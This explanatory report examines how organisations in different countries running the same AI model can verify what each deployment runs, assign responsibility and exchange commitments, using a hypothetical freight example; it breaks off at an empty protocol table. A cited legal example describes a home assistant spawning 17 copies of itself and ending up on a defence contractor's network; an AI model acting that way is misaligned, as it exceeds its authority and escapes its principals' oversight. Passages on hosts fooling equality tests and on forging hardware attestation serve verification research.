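# Coordinating deployments of one AI system run by different organisations in different countries

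## How one AI system comes to have many operators

Organisations in different countries often run the same AI model at the same time, each for its own purposes and under its own country's laws. A hospital in one country and a shipping company in another may use the same language model without knowing about each other. Getting such organisations to follow common rules is partly an old problem, which airlines, banks and power companies have all had to solve. The newer part is that copies of one model tend to interpret a situation similarly and make the same mistakes, so their actions can coincide even when their operators have had no contact.

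A trained model is in practice a very large file of numbers, called weights. The organisation that trained the model is its developer, but anyone who has the weights and enough computing power can run it. An operator puts the model to work by writing its standing instructions, connecting it to software tools and deciding what it is permitted to do. The whole installation, including its logs, is called a deployment. One deployment may have thousands of instances at once, each a running copy of the model with its own task and context.

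Some instances only answer questions, while others work as agents. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), which the Gradient Institute prepared for the Australian government in August, reserves the word "agent" for a system that works in a loop, planning a step, acting through its tools, observing the outcome and repeating. Every agent acts on the authority of a person or organisation, called its principal. Agents now account for most of the text that passes through at least one large marketplace, OpenRouter, which forwards customers' requests to models from dozens of developers. According to OpenRouter's *State of AI 2026* (2026), 79% of the marketplace's tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) came through access keys with agent-like usage in November 2026, up from 19% in December 2025.

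The companies, model and figures in the following freight example are hypothetical. A German freight forwarder, which arranges transport for other firms, books a container of machine parts from a factory in Vietnam to a buyer in São Paulo. The container changes ships in Singapore, where a port operator assigns berths and yard space. A Brazilian customs broker prepares the import papers.

All three companies use the same downloadable model. The forwarder sends its requests to the developer's own service, and the port operator rents the model from a cloud company. The broker downloaded the weights, trained them further on Brazilian customs documents, and runs the modified copy on servers in its own office. On a busy morning the forwarder has 400 instances running, the port operator 150 and the broker 50. That makes three deployments and 600 instances, but the developer deals directly with only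 the forwarder. When one of the broker's instances files a declaration, the broker is the operator, but the principal is the buyer in São Paulo, on whose authority the declaration is filed.

### Three routes to the same model

The broker's route exists because some developers publish their weights. When a developer keeps its weights closed, an operator can reach the model only through that developer or a cloud company the developer has licensed.

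Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI, is available by all three routes. Moonshot first offered it through its own apps and programming interface, then published the weights on Hugging Face, the main public library of models, according to TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026). On 5 November, Microsoft added the model to Foundry, its cloud catalogue, at $2.30 per million tokens read and $11.50 per million written (Microsoft, 2026). Foundry also offers downloadable models from OpenAI, Mistral, DeepSeek and several other developers.

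More than one company may stand between a cloud customer and the developer. Microsoft (2026) announced a second offering a few days later, in which Fireworks, another firm, supplies the infrastructure that runs K3.1 Pro and Microsoft handles deployment and governance. Developers can earn revenue from such hosts. Amazon's Bedrock service added the earlier Kimi K3 in September, and 吕 (2026), in *Kimi与海外云厂商分成模式正式落地*, reported that the hosts pay Moonshot a share of revenue that depends on how much customers use the model. Alibaba Cloud made a similar deal, so an American and a Chinese cloud company now sell access to the same weights.

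Running the weights locally is much more demanding for the operator. K3.1 Pro has 2.8 trillion parameters, the individual numbers in the file. At one byte each, they fill 2.8 terabytes of memory, which requires a rack of specialised chips. A firm the size of the Brazilian broker would choose a far smaller model, which is why the invented freight model is small. Huawei has announced support for K3.1 Pro on its Ascend processors, so the hardware used to run the same model can also vary from country to country.

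A program uses the model in much the same way through any of these routes. It sends text to a network address, called an endpoint, and gets text back. *Toward Collective Model Intelligence* (SinapisAI team, 2026) records a model separately from the endpoints that serve it, because two endpoints with the same version can still differ in price and delay, and hosts can also differ in how they serve the weights. The routes differ more in who controls what. The entries below follow from whose machines the model runs on, though a particular contract can change some of them.

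| | Developer's own service | Cloud company | Downloaded weights, run locally |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | The developer holds them | The cloud company, or a firm it hires, holds a copy | The operator holds a copy and can alter it |
| Instructions | The operator writes them; the developer can add rules of its own | The operator writes them; the host can add filters | The operator alone |
| Tools | The operator connects them; the developer may supply some | The operator connects them; the host may supply some | The operator alone |
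| Logs | The developer can record every request; the operator records its own side | The host can record every request; the operator records its own side; the developer usually sees neither | The operator alone |
| Updates | The developer chooses the date and can retire old versions | The host chooses which versions to offer | The operator, who may never update |
| Power to switch off | The developer, for every customer; the operator, for itself | The host, for every customer; the operator, for itself; the developer only through its contract with the host | The operator alone |

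Suppose the developer of the freight model finds that it misreads dates on certain bills of lading. The developer can fix the forwarder's version the same night. The port operator gets the fix when its cloud company offers the new version. The broker has its own copy of the weights, which nobody can recall, so it gets the fix only if it learns of the fault and downloads the new weights, and it then has to repeat its own training on them. Until then, the three companies will read the same date differently while believing they run the same model. None of them can stop the others from using a faulty version, and the developer can't stop the port operator or the broker.

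### How many operators use downloadable models

Models with downloadable weights handled 78% of OpenRouter's tokens in the week of 23 November 2026, up from 31% in the first week of December 2025. These models are cheap, and closed models still accounted for nearly three-quarters of spending. Over the year, the number of companies serving models through OpenRouter rose from 78 to 131, and several often compete to serve the same model.

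Those figures describe the cloud route better than the local one. OpenRouter counts only requests that pass through its own service, so its figures would leave out the Brazilian broker. *The Misunderstood Small Model Market*, an article on Mozilla.ai's blog, criticises such data for omitting small models that run on operators' own machines.

Download counts are a closer, though rough, measure of the local route. Fortune (2026) reported Alibaba's announcement that its Qwen family had passed 3 billion downloads in six months, and gave Hugging Face's 2026 counts of 418 million for Google's models and 227 million for Meta's. TNW's *Qwen is the world’s most downloaded open model* gives Hugging Face's figure for Qwen as 2,045 million for the year to August, about a third lower than Alibaba's. Alibaba also distributes models through its own platform, which may explain part of the gap. Neither figure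 measures deployments, because one company's servers can download the same file hundreds of times and a single download can serve a whole ministry.

Modified copies like the broker's are common. Constellation Research, quoting the Hugging Face report, reports that other people have built 151,448 models from Qwen, with some 180 to 210 new ones appearing each day in the first seven months of 2026. Although operators have millions of models to choose from, they tend to choose the same few. Public libraries held 2.96 million model repositories in August, according to figures cited by theCUBE Research, and 1.5% of them accounted for 99.2% of downloads.

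The developer is also quite likely to be abroad. Chinese open models overtook American ones in the summer of 2025, according to *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026), and accounted for 41% of Hugging Face downloads over a year (Hugging Face, 2026). Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Rank First in Call Volume on OpenRouter* (2026) reports that Chinese models handled about 111 trillion of 210 trillion tokens on OpenRouter in the week to 22 November. The American and Chinese governments have both noticed, and Beijing has been weighing curbs on foreign access to its best models, according to TNW.

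### Agreeing, exchanging messages and acting alike

Coordination between deployments can mean that the operators agree on something, that their instances exchange messages, or that the instances simply behave the same way. Each needs a different remedy.

People at the forwarder, the port operator and the broker might agree on which version of the model each company will run, what their agents may promise, and whom to call outside working hours. When one company finds a fault, the other two can then learn of it before it affects them. Such agreements can also be dangerous, most clearly between rivals. If competing forwarders agree on how their agents should price a container, they have formed a cartel, regardless of which software sets the prices.

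Messages let the instances settle particular cases themselves. If the ship from Vietnam runs late, the forwarder's agent can ask the port's agent for a later slot and have it within seconds, while both offices are closed. But messages can also pass on mistakes. Reid and colleagues give the example of a field labelled "deadline", which can mean different things to two companies even when both follow the same message format. One might use it for the hour when papers are due, and the other for the hour when the ship leaves. They say a shared model makes the problem worse, because the receiving agent has the same blind spots as the sender and is less likely to catch the error.

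Instances of the same model can act alike without any agreement or message between them, and this can be useful. If the broker's instance has to guess how the port's instance will label a shipment, it has a fair chance of guessing right because both run on very similar weights. But if a strike closes a terminal, the forwarder's 400 instances read the notice, and so do the instances of every other forwarder that uses the model. Each looks for a quiet alternative, and many choose the same port, which is then no longer quiet. Reid and colleagues list this as a separate risk, "correlated decision-making at scale", in which many agents respond to a common signal with the same decision at the same moment, without explicit coordination. Rules about messages between instances do not prevent this, because the instances send none.

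### What an operator gives up as its agents meet others

How much an operator can do about these dangers depends on the rules that bind the agents on each side of an interaction. Reid and colleagues sort deployments into three tiers by the minimum governance that any two interacting agents share.

In the first tier, singular governance, one organisation governs every agent. The forwarder's 400 instances belong here as long as they deal only with one another. The forwarder sets their goals and permissions, and it can inspect, test or halt all of them. Reid and colleagues treat a model supplier as a partner in deploying the same agent, so a company that rents its model can still be in this tier. That seems right as a matter of authority, but it overlooks the developer's ability, shown in the control table, to replace the forwarder's model when it chooses. The small broker has more complete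 control of its 50 instances than the forwarder has of its 400, because it keeps the weights on its own servers.

Federated governance begins when agents of several organisations meet under rules that all have accepted. The members may write the rules together, or a go-between such as a marketplace may set them. At this step, the operator loses the ability to inspect and control the whole system. The port operator can still stop its own instances, but it cannot read the broker's logs or see how the broker has altered the model, and it cannot test the three deployments together unless the others take part. It also cannot take back a commitment by itself. If one of its agents confirms a berth in error and the forwarder has already booked a ship as a result, the remedy is a negotiation or a lawsuit, both of which are much slower than the agents' own transactions.

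The common framework can return some of that control. Its agreement layer lets members bind themselves to disclosure, joint tests and a way of settling disputes. Its technical layer supplies message formats and shared identity and monitoring systems. Little of this exists yet. Reid and colleagues consulted companies in mid-2026 and found that deliberately connected agents were rare even within a single organisation. Freight is one of the industries closer to this kind of coordination. Agents from the company HappyRobot already negotiate rates and handle bookings for DHL, Ryder and Flexport, though the carriers they deal with are still mostly represented by people.

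In open environments, the last tier, the agents have no common authority above them. The operator no longer has anyone who can vouch for the other side, require it to disclose anything or order a general halt. It still controls its own conduct, so it can limit what its agents are able to do so that a hostile stranger could gain little from them, or it can adopt voluntary standards and look for other operators that do the same. Reid and colleagues describe the infrastructure for the second option, such as identity and reputation registries, as largely immature.

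An operator chooses its tier by where it deploys, but it can misjudge which tier it is in. The broker may think of its public enquiry address as a service for human customers. Once an importer's personal assistant software writes to that address, the broker's agents are dealing with an agent that no common rules cover.

The tier also limits what an operator can learn about how similar the agents are. A single organisation chooses whether to run all its agents on one model, and can mix in others if it is worried about the risk. When several organisations use the same model, their separate purchases happen to coincide, which the port operator can neither influence nor observe unless the agreement requires members to name their models. In an open environment, a stranger's agent can claim to run any model, and the port operator will rarely be able to check.

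## Establishing what each deployment runs and who answers for it

Before the port operator acts on a request from an unfamiliar agent, it needs to know what software produced the request and which person or company is responsible for it. Evidence for one does little to establish the other. A signed record can show that a registered German company operates the agent without showing which version of the model the company runs. If a test shows that the model closely matches the published weights, the port operator still doesn't know whom it could hold legally liable.

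### Why one named model behaves differently at different hosts

Many hosts save memory by rounding each of the model's weights from 16 bits to 8 or 4, which engineers call quantisation. This slightly changes the probability that the model assigns to each possible next token. Most of these changes are harmless, but each token influences those after it, so one different token near the start can lead to a different answer.

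Unrounded weights don't guarantee identical output either. Computers round after every addition, so the same numbers added in a different order can give a slightly different total. Thinking Machines Lab, an American AI company, measured the effect in *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025). Its engineers asked one Qwen model 1,000 times to describe the physicist Richard Feynman, with random sampling switched off, and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 placed Feynman's birth in "Queens, New York" and eight in "New York City". The server processed requests in batches, and the batch size, which depends on how many other customers are waiting, changed the order of the additions. After the engineers rewrote the routines so that batch size made no difference, all 1,000 responses matched.

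The serving software, which loads the weights and answers requests, can cause much larger differences. It puts a conversation into the exact format the model was trained on, applies settings such as how long the model may reason, and turns the model's output into tool calls. In August 2025 the testing firm Artificial Analysis ran OpenAI's downloadable model gpt-oss-120b through the same mathematics competition 32 times at each of about a dozen hosts. The best hosts scored 93.3%, Amazon 83.3%, Microsoft's Azure 80.0% and a host called CompactifAI 36.7%. A Microsoft engineer traced Azure's result to an old version of vLLM, a widely used serving program, which applied medium reasoning effort even when customers requested high.

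A developer's own service can go wrong while the cloud companies' copies work normally. Anthropic runs its Claude models on chips from Amazon, Nvidia and Google. *A postmortem of three recent issues* (September 2025) describes three overlapping faults. The first sent some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers configured for much longer inputs. It affected 0.8% of requests in early August and, after a routine change in how Anthropic spread its traffic, 16% in the worst hour, on 31 August. On Amazon's Bedrock the share peaked at 0.18%, and on Google's cloud it stayed below 0.0004%. The second fault, on Google's chips, occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers. The third came from a compiler, the program that translates the model's code for the chip. Some steps ran at 16-bit precision and others at 32-bit, so they could produce different results for which token was most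 probable, and the best token was sometimes excluded. Neither of the last two faults reached the cloud companies' customers. Anthropic's routine evaluations missed the problems, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake.

Operators then add differences on purpose, though all three companies can still truthfully give the same model name. The forwarder's standing instructions might require its agents to confirm every date, while the port operator's cloud company filters some requests before they reach the model. The Brazilian broker made the largest change, because its extra training altered the model's weights. Its copy is probably better at customs codes and may be worse at something nobody has tested.

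### Testing for sameness from outside

An honest host's answers to the same prompt vary, so a test has to compare distributions of answers. Gao, Liang and Guestrin describe such a test in *Model Equality Testing* (2024). It collects several answers to each prompt from both the host and a trusted copy of the weights, then measures whether answers from the same source resemble each other more than answers from different sources. With an average of ten answers per prompt, the test had a median power of 77.4%, meaning it caught a typical alteration about three times in four. In the summer of 2024 the researchers applied it to 31 endpoints serving four of Meta's Llama models, and 11 differed detectably from the weights Meta had published. A detected difference may be harmless, and the test can't show whether it is.

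For agents, the differences that matter most are in tool calls, because errors in them can leave a booking unmade or make the wrong one. In September 2025, Moonshot began checking tool calls by hosts of its Kimi models with a public test called the K2 Vendor Verifier. The test sends a fixed set of requests, 4,000 in the later version, to Moonshot's own service and to each host. One score measures how often the host's copy and Moonshot's call a tool on the same requests. The other measures how many of the host's tool calls follow the required format.

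Linian Wang's account on the vLLM project's blog, *Chasing 100% Accuracy* (2025), shows that a deployment can perform badly even with the correct weights. In the test, Moonshot's service made 1,286 valid tool calls and no invalid ones, while Wang's first attempt with vLLM made only 218 valid calls. The software omitted the marker that opens the model's reply, mishandled empty messages and discarded calls whose identifiers differed slightly from the expected form. Repairs raised the number of valid calls to 971, but about a quarter of the attempted calls were still invalid, many of them naming tools that the request had not offered. Moonshot's service has a component called the Enforcer that restricts the model to the tools on offer, and this did not come with the weights. An operator that downloads a model may therefore lack part of what made it reliable on the developer's service. Moonshot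 has since expanded the test into the Kimi Vendor Verifier, which adds image, mathematics and coding tasks and takes about 15 hours on two eight-chip servers.

The freight companies could run a smaller test. Suppose that the forwarder's deployment makes a valid call 95% of the time, and the port operator fears that its own manages only 90%. They will accept a 5% chance of reporting a difference where none exists (the significance level) and want an 80% chance of detecting this one if it does (the power). The number of trials that each deployment needs is approximately

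n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.95 × 0.05 + 0.90 × 0.10) ÷ (0.95 − 0.90)² ≈ 430

The first bracket holds the cut-offs on the normal curve for the chosen significance and power. The second measures how much the results vary by chance, and the divisor is the square of the gap. Because the gap is squared, small gaps take many trials to detect. Telling 95% from 94% takes more than 8,000 per deployment. Comparing all three companies with one another takes three tests, and keeping the overall risk of a false alarm at 5% raises the requirement from 430 to about 575 trials per deployment. Giving both deployments the same requests can greatly reduce the number needed. If the weaker deployment fails on everything that the stronger one fails on, plus some more, about 155 shared requests are enough.

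Equal success rates are also weaker evidence than they appear. Two deployments that each fail 5% of the time may fail on the same requests or on entirely different ones, and one could catch the other's errors only where their failures differ. The companies should therefore keep the result for each request as well as the totals.

A dishonest host can defeat many of these tests. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai and colleagues, 2025) examined hosts that send only some requests to a cheaper model, and found that tests based on output text alone struggle to detect either this or quantisation. A host could also recognise the test prompts and treat them differently. Stronger methods need more cooperation from the host. *DiFR* (Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) had the host fix its random sampling seed, then compared its tokens with those a trusted copy would have produced from the same seed.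 About 300 tokens were enough to identify 4-bit quantisation almost perfectly. Anyone can run such a check on a model with downloadable weights, but only the developer or a host with a copy can check a closed model, and the broker's modified copy can be compared only with itself.

### What hardware attestation proves

Remote attestation also provides evidence, from the machine itself. Some processors contain a secret signing key installed by the manufacturer. When such a processor starts, it computes a digest, a short code that changes if any part of the software it loads changes. The port operator sends the broker's machine a random number, and the processor signs the number together with the digest. The port operator then checks that the signature comes from a genuine chip, that the random number is the one it sent (so the answer is not an old recording) and that the digest is one it expects.

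A successful check proves that a genuine chip loaded particular software. It covers the weights only if that software also computes a digest of the weights file and includes it in the signed statement. The developer can publish the right digest for the original file, but for the broker's retrained file, attestation shows only that the weights are the same ones the broker registered earlier. It does not show whether those weights are any good, what instructions the operator supplies later, or whether the customs database returns true answers. Linking a given message to the attested machine requires separate proof, usually by including the connection's encryption key in what the chip signs.

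The guarantee is also weakest where the freight companies need it most, on servers the broker physically controls. In October 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and the firm Synkhronix published an attack called TEE.fail. They placed a device costing less than 1,000 US dollars between a server's processor and its memory, extracted the keys used for attestation and forged statements that passed as valid. The attack requires physical access to the machine, which a cloud customer lacks but the broker has, because its servers are in its own office.

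### Which unit answers: model, deployment or instance

Suppose one of the broker's instances files a false customs value and then shuts down. In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) ask who or what the law should treat as having acted in such a case. In their example, a home assistant starts 17 copies of itself to improve a slow internet connection, and the copies consult other companies' models. Months later, investigators arrive because the house has been using a defence contractor's network. By then some of the agents no longer exist, and no company recognises the agent that approved the connection.

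Arbel and colleagues distinguish two kinds of identity for AI agents. Thin identity links each action to a human principal, much as banks must identify their customers. Thick identity separates the agents from one another by finding stable units with coherent goals that a penalty could influence. Arbel and colleagues consider thin identity necessary but insufficient, because the principal may be abroad, insolvent or unable to foresee what the agent would do. They point out that employment law holds both a violent employee and the shop that hired him liable.

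A penalty works only if it falls on the right unit, which Arbel and colleagues illustrate with identical twins. If Anna always takes the blame for Betty's misbehaviour and Betty doesn't care about Anna, punishing Anna deters nobody. If each twin is content so long as either succeeds, the law must punish both. For the freight companies, the right unit depends on where the agents' goals come from. If the 600 instances get their goals mostly from shared training, a penalty on the broker's 50 leaves 550 others pursuing the same goals. If each instance gets its goals from its operator's instructions, the three deployments are separate agents. According to Arbel and colleagues, neither the model, the instance nor the single conversation reliably matches a set of goals.

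Their solution is the "A-corp", a company owned by identifiable humans and run by AIs, with its own property and a digital certificate on everything it does. Its AI managers would need the company's money and computing power, so they would admit only AIs that shared their goals, and badly organised A-corps would go bankrupt. They predict that this competition would produce coherent units, but no A-corp exists yet. A-corps would also be separated by owner, so two of them running the same weights might share goals across the legal boundary and not mind which of them wins.

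For work between companies today, the deployment is the most useful unit to hold responsible. Its operator chose the instructions and permissions, has assets, and can stop the agents. If the model were the unit, the developer would have to answer for a retrained file it has never seen. An individual instance may finish its task within minutes and has nothing to pay damages with. Records should still name the model version, deployment, instance and principal. Investigators can use the model version to find who else may have the same fault, and the instance number to find the right log.

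### Issuing, checking and revoking a credential

An identity credential puts those facts in a form that another company's software can verify. *InterSAGE* (Zou, Guo and colleagues, 2026) proposes the most detailed current design, the Agent Identity Card. The card combines four facts, each controlled by a different party: the developer's signing key, a digest of the agent's code, the human operator's verified login, and the context, which includes the customer account and region. The developer here is whoever built the agent software, which may be a different company from the one that trained the model.

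An employee of the forwarder requests a card for a booking agent by submitting the agent's name, the permissions it needs and proof of a login. A protected component on the forwarder's machine, called the kernel, generates a public key, which anyone may see, and a private key, which stays in the kernel. Even the agent can only request signatures made with the private key. A central registry then confirms the developer's enrolment, compares the code digest, and checks that the requested permissions fall within the maximum that the developer declared. If all three checks pass, the registry signs the card.

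When the booking agent contacts the port's agent, each side checks the other:

1. The forwarder's kernel looks up both cards and checks their signatures, expiry dates and revocation status.
2. It signs a fresh random number, valid for 60 seconds, and sends it to the port's kernel.
3. The port's kernel verifies the signature against the public key on the card and returns a signed number of its own.
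4. Both sides compute the permissions that the two cards have in common, and the port's own policy may narrow them further.
5. Each kernel issues a short-lived token that limits the session to what remains.

The fourth step suits agents that share a list of technical permissions, such as reading a file. It suits trade less well because the parties have different powers. The port is allowed to assign berths and the forwarder is not, so keeping only the permissions they share would exclude the berth assignment that the forwarder came for. The designers would need a permission that both cards can carry, such as "take part in a berth booking".

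An agent may start helpers and give them cards, but a helper's permissions can't exceed its parent's and its card can't outlast the parent's. The operator or the registry can cancel a card or let it expire, which also disables every card beneath it. Other companies' cards keep working, because an agent can issue helper cards only within its own customer account. If the forwarder revokes its booking agent's card, the agent's helpers lose their authority, but the port's agents keep theirs and any berth already booked stays booked. A kernel that saves lookup results to avoid delay may accept a cancelled card until it receives notice of the cancellation. Zou and colleagues suggest that the registry send these notices at once.

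The card does little to show whether two deployments run the same system. Its digest covers the agent's code or container, the package in which the code runs. If that code calls a model at a network address, the host can replace the model without changing the digest. A separate usage record gives the model's name and version, but the forwarder's own kernel signs it, so the port operator has to trust the forwarder. An attestation of the weights could provide some of the missing evidence.

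Zou and colleagues present a design and leave formal proofs, performance measurements and attack tests to later papers. They assume that the registry is honest and that nobody has stolen its main key. They expect several registries to coexist but haven't yet worked out how one would recognise another's cards.

### China's registries and the border

China is furthest along in building a national system. On 26 June 2026 its standards authority released seven documents on connecting agents, the country's first (Cao, 2026, *AI agents get ‘digital ID cards’ under China’s first connectivity standard*). Registration providers verify an agent, open an account for it, assign it a unique code and issue its credentials, according to the Chinese Ministry of Industry and Information Technology's *AI Enters the “Era of Collaboration”!* (2026). They can later suspend, reactivate or revoke the registration.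 The documents are guidance for now, but the authority plans to make the identity codes compulsory after pilot projects. SESEC's *China will Accelerate Agentic AI Standardization* (2026), written for a European standards office in China, warns that every agent operating in the country may soon need one.

*Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents* (He, Shan and colleagues, 2026) describes a separate identity layer meant to hold principals accountable without showing their names to the businesses they deal with. A person first proves their identity, including by a face check, to a service of the Ministry of Public Security. The service gives the State Information Center, a public institution under the national planning agency, a reference number for that person but no name. The person then registers each agent's public key with the Center, which signs a credential stating that a verified principal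 stands behind the agent. Only the ministry can link the reference number to a name, and only the Center can link it to an agent, so tracing an agent to a named person requires both.

When an agent calls a service that requires accountability, it produces a fresh proof from its credential, and the service keeps the proof. If the agent causes harm, a legal authority orders the Center to hand over the reference number and then orders the ministry to reveal the name. Revocation takes effect at the next call that needs a proof. The Center may block a principal's agents only if an authorised agency formally requests it. Which agencies qualify and how a blocked person could appeal remain unsettled.

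He and colleagues built the system, and the first author heads a company with shares in the venture that operates it. They wrote before its launch, planned for the third quarter of 2026, so they report no results from use. They acknowledge three weaknesses. Law and procedure keep the two halves apart, with no cryptographic barrier, so a state that can compel both bodies can identify anyone. Someone can pay a stranger to pass the face check and then register agents in the stranger's name. Helper agents that share their parent's key are indistinguishable from it, so a trace can identify the group but not the individual agent.

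The credentials do not carry over to other countries, because their value depends on Chinese institutions. The port operator in Singapore could verify the signature on a Chinese agent's proof. In a dispute, however, it could not order the State Information Center to hand over anything, and no treaty obliges the Center to answer a Singaporean court about an agent. Registration also depends on Chinese institutions, because the system checks companies against China's business register, where a German forwarder without a Chinese subsidiary won't appear. He and colleagues say that mutual recognition agreements would be needed and that none exists for agents. They predict that countries with strong judicial oversight will refuse tracing requests from countries without it, and that the agent economy will split between the two groups.

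### The precedent of web certificates

The web had to solve a similar problem of identifying strangers across borders. When someone visits a bank's site, the browser receives a certificate that ties the site's domain name to a public key. Dozens of organisations, called certificate authorities, issue these certificates. The browser accepts one only if its issuer is on a list that the browser or operating system carries. Apple, Google, Microsoft and Mozilla maintain the main lists. An issuer removed from these lists has almost nothing left to sell, so a few companies can discipline issuers worldwide without a treaty.

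Browser makers removed DigiNotar, a Dutch certificate issuer, from their lists of trusted issuers in 2011. An intruder had entered its network in June and by July was creating certificates for other organisations' sites. DigiNotar discovered this on 19 July and revoked the false certificates it could find, but did not tell browser makers or the public. It missed one for google.com, which someone used in August to impersonate Google to users in Iran, making it possible to read their email. Google's Chrome browser had a built-in list of the issuers allowed to certify Google's sites, so it warned an Iranian user, who posted the warning on a Google help forum. The security firm Fox-IT later counted 531 false certificates and found that about 300,000 internet addresses, nearly all in Iran, had encountered the Google one.

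Revoking certificates one at a time could not fix this, because the intruder had interfered with DigiNotar's records and nobody could list every certificate to revoke. Within days of the warning, Google, Microsoft and Mozilla stopped trusting DigiNotar altogether. The removal also harmed uninvolved parties, because the Dutch government used DigiNotar for its online services. Mozilla at first kept trusting the government's certificates, but stopped when the government withdrew its confidence in DigiNotar on 3 September. Microsoft delayed its update in the Netherlands by about a week, at the government's request, to give public bodies time to replace their certificates. A court declared DigiNotar bankrupt on 20 September.

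Two later reforms would also suit agents. Chrome and Safari now require issuers to enter certificates in public logs, where a company can spot one it never requested. A similar log would help the broker find a false card in its name, though it would also show competitors how many agents the broker runs. The industry is cutting the maximum life of a certificate from 398 days to 47 by 2029, because browsers often accept a certificate when they can't check whether it has been revoked, and an agent's card could expire within hours.

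Several groups hope to reuse the domain system directly. *DNS-Native AI Agent Naming and Resolution* (Cui, 2025), a draft that lapsed in June 2026, proposed giving each agent a domain name and publishing its key in the domain's records. In June 2026, the Linux Foundation (2026), which hosts open-source projects, announced plans for an Agent Name Service that would also build on the domain system. *W3C, IETF, and the Emerging Shape of AI Standards* (Flanagan, 2026) reports that a group at the Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes many of the internet's technical standards, is working on cryptographic proof of identity for automated visitors to websites.

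The comparison with agents fails first because the issuer has to verify much more. A web certificate certifies only that its holder controls a domain name, which an issuer can test in seconds by asking the applicant to publish a chosen code there. An agent's card contains claims about the agent's software, its authority and the person responsible for it. No remote test can settle these claims, and some can become false an hour after the registry signs the card. A badly retrained customs agent could still hold a valid card, just as a fraudulent shop can hold a valid web certificate.

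Agents also have no counterpart to the browser makers. Nearly everyone reaches the web through a handful of browsers, while the forwarder, the port operator and the broker each decide which registries their agents accept. Large cloud companies could impose a common list of registries on their customers, but the broker runs its agents on its own servers, so the list would not apply to it. Governments may choose the list themselves, as China intends to do within its borders. A forwarder trading with both Shanghai and São Paulo would then need a card from each system, and the loss of one would not invalidate the other.

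## Letting deployments exchange requests and make commitments

A valid identity credential shows the port operator which company an agent acts for. To do business, the two companies' agents also need a common way to make requests, negotiate prices and record the result. Published agent protocols supply part of this. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic introduced in late 2024, specifies how an agent uses a tool such as a database. Agent2Agent (A2A), which Google published in April 2025, specifies how one agent hands work to another.

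A2A is designed for agents that cannot see inside each other. *A2A v1.0* (Ghumare, 2026), a guide for programmers, explains that the requesting side sees a description of the other agent, a task number and the task's progress, but never the other agent's tools, memory, model or plan. Companies can therefore deal with each other without exposing their systems.

### One request, from discovery to record

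Suppose the ship from Vietnam runs a day late. The forwarder has 40 containers aboard, including the machine parts, and they will miss their connection in Singapore. The forwarder's agent needs to arrange for the port operator to store them and load them onto the next ship to Brazil.

The forwarder's agent first has to find the port operator's agent. Under A2A version 1.0, which its maintainers froze on 12 March 2026, the port operator publishes an agent card, a file at a fixed address on its website that gives the agent's name, skills, network addresses and login method. A2A has no standard registry, so the forwarder must already know the port operator's web domain or find it in a catalogue. The card describes each skill only by a name, tags and examples, so the forwarder's model must infer whether "yard services" covers a missed connection. In MCP, an agent that has a server's address can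 request a list of its tools.

Next, each side checks the other. The agent card lists the credentials the port operator accepts, and Google's 2025 specification already required the receiving side to authenticate every request. The port operator can also sign its card so that the forwarder can detect any changes to it. Ghumare warns that a valid signature doesn't show whether the company that signed the card can be trusted.

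MCP relies on OAuth, the system behind "log in with" buttons on websites, in which an authorization server gives software limited permissions. An agent working across companies may deal with several such servers. According to *Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28* (Tabata, 2026), the current version of MCP requires the agent's software to check which server sent a response, if the response names a server. MCP also ties the software's credentials to the server that issued them, so the forwarder's agent can't use credentials from the broker's server with the port operator's server.

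The forwarder's agent then states the task in a message, which can contain text, files, links or structured data. The port's agent either answers at once or opens a numbered task. A task can be submitted, in progress, or paused for more information or authorisation, and it ends as completed, failed, cancelled or rejected. A2A has no fields for a container, a departure time or a price, so the operators have to agree on their own. MCP is stricter about message format. The Agentic AI Foundation, which maintains both protocols, explains in its guide to MCP's July 2026 version that each tool comes with a contract in JSON Schema, a language for listing the fields a message must contain and their types.

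The port's agent quotes $450 per container, or $18,000 in all, and pauses the task for a reply. The forwarder's agent offers $300, and after two more rounds they agree on $350, or $14,000 in all. A2A carries all of these as ordinary messages and does not mark which are offers and which are acceptances, so the companies could later dispute whether "$350 would work" closed the deal. They should define those message types themselves and put an expiry time on every offer.

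MCP has a narrower mechanism for questions that arise while a tool is running. The tool's server can now return a request for input, and the agent's software then repeats the original call with the answer attached, according to the maintainers' release announcement (Model Context Protocol, 2026). The database company Supabase intends to use this to confirm the cost of a new project before creating it.

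Neither protocol defines a binding agreement. When an A2A task reaches "completed", the forwarder knows only that the port's agent reports its work as finished. The companies need a separate document, signed by both sides, that lists the 40 container numbers, the price and currency, the dates and the cancellation terms. Payment also uses other protocols.

To carry out the job, the port's agent calls its yard-planning software, perhaps through MCP, and the forwarder sees none of this. To check progress, the forwarder can ask at intervals, keep a connection open, or supply an address to which the port's agent sends notices. A2A requires at least one attempt to deliver each notice and allows duplicates. If the forwarder's software orders a truck for every notice that a container is ready, a duplicate could bring a second truck. Both companies therefore need to give every action a unique number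 and ignore repeats.

Each A2A task has an ID and a history, and a second ID groups related tasks. But each company keeps its own records, and A2A does not require either company to make them tamper-proof. Xiong, Liu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Towards a Trustworthy and Governable Internet of Agentics* that hiding the agents' inner workings makes it harder to verify what happened and assign liability, and that serious use will require fuller audit trails than A2A guarantees. The freight companies could exchange cryptographic hashes of their records after each agreement, which would expose any later alteration.

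### Six requirements and five protocols

A single purchase needs only a buyer and a seller, but groups of agents might also have to decide things together, such as whether to admit a new member or accept a disputed safety report. *Governance Gaps in Agent Interoperability Protocols* (Kang and Diponegoro, June 2026) examines whether five protocols support such decisions. It draws six requirements from parliamentary procedure, research on institutions and standards for corporate oversight.

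The evaluation covered MCP, A2A, IBM's Agent Communication Protocol (ACP), the Agent Network Protocol (ANP), which routes messages between agents without a central registry, and ERC-8004, a draft standard for registries of agents on the Ethereum blockchain. A protocol was graded "supported" on a requirement if its specification met the whole definition, "partial" if it met some of it, and "absent" if it contained nothing relevant. No protocol was graded "supported" on any requirement.

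| Requirement | What the protocol would have to define | MCP | A2A | ACP | ANP | ERC-8004 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
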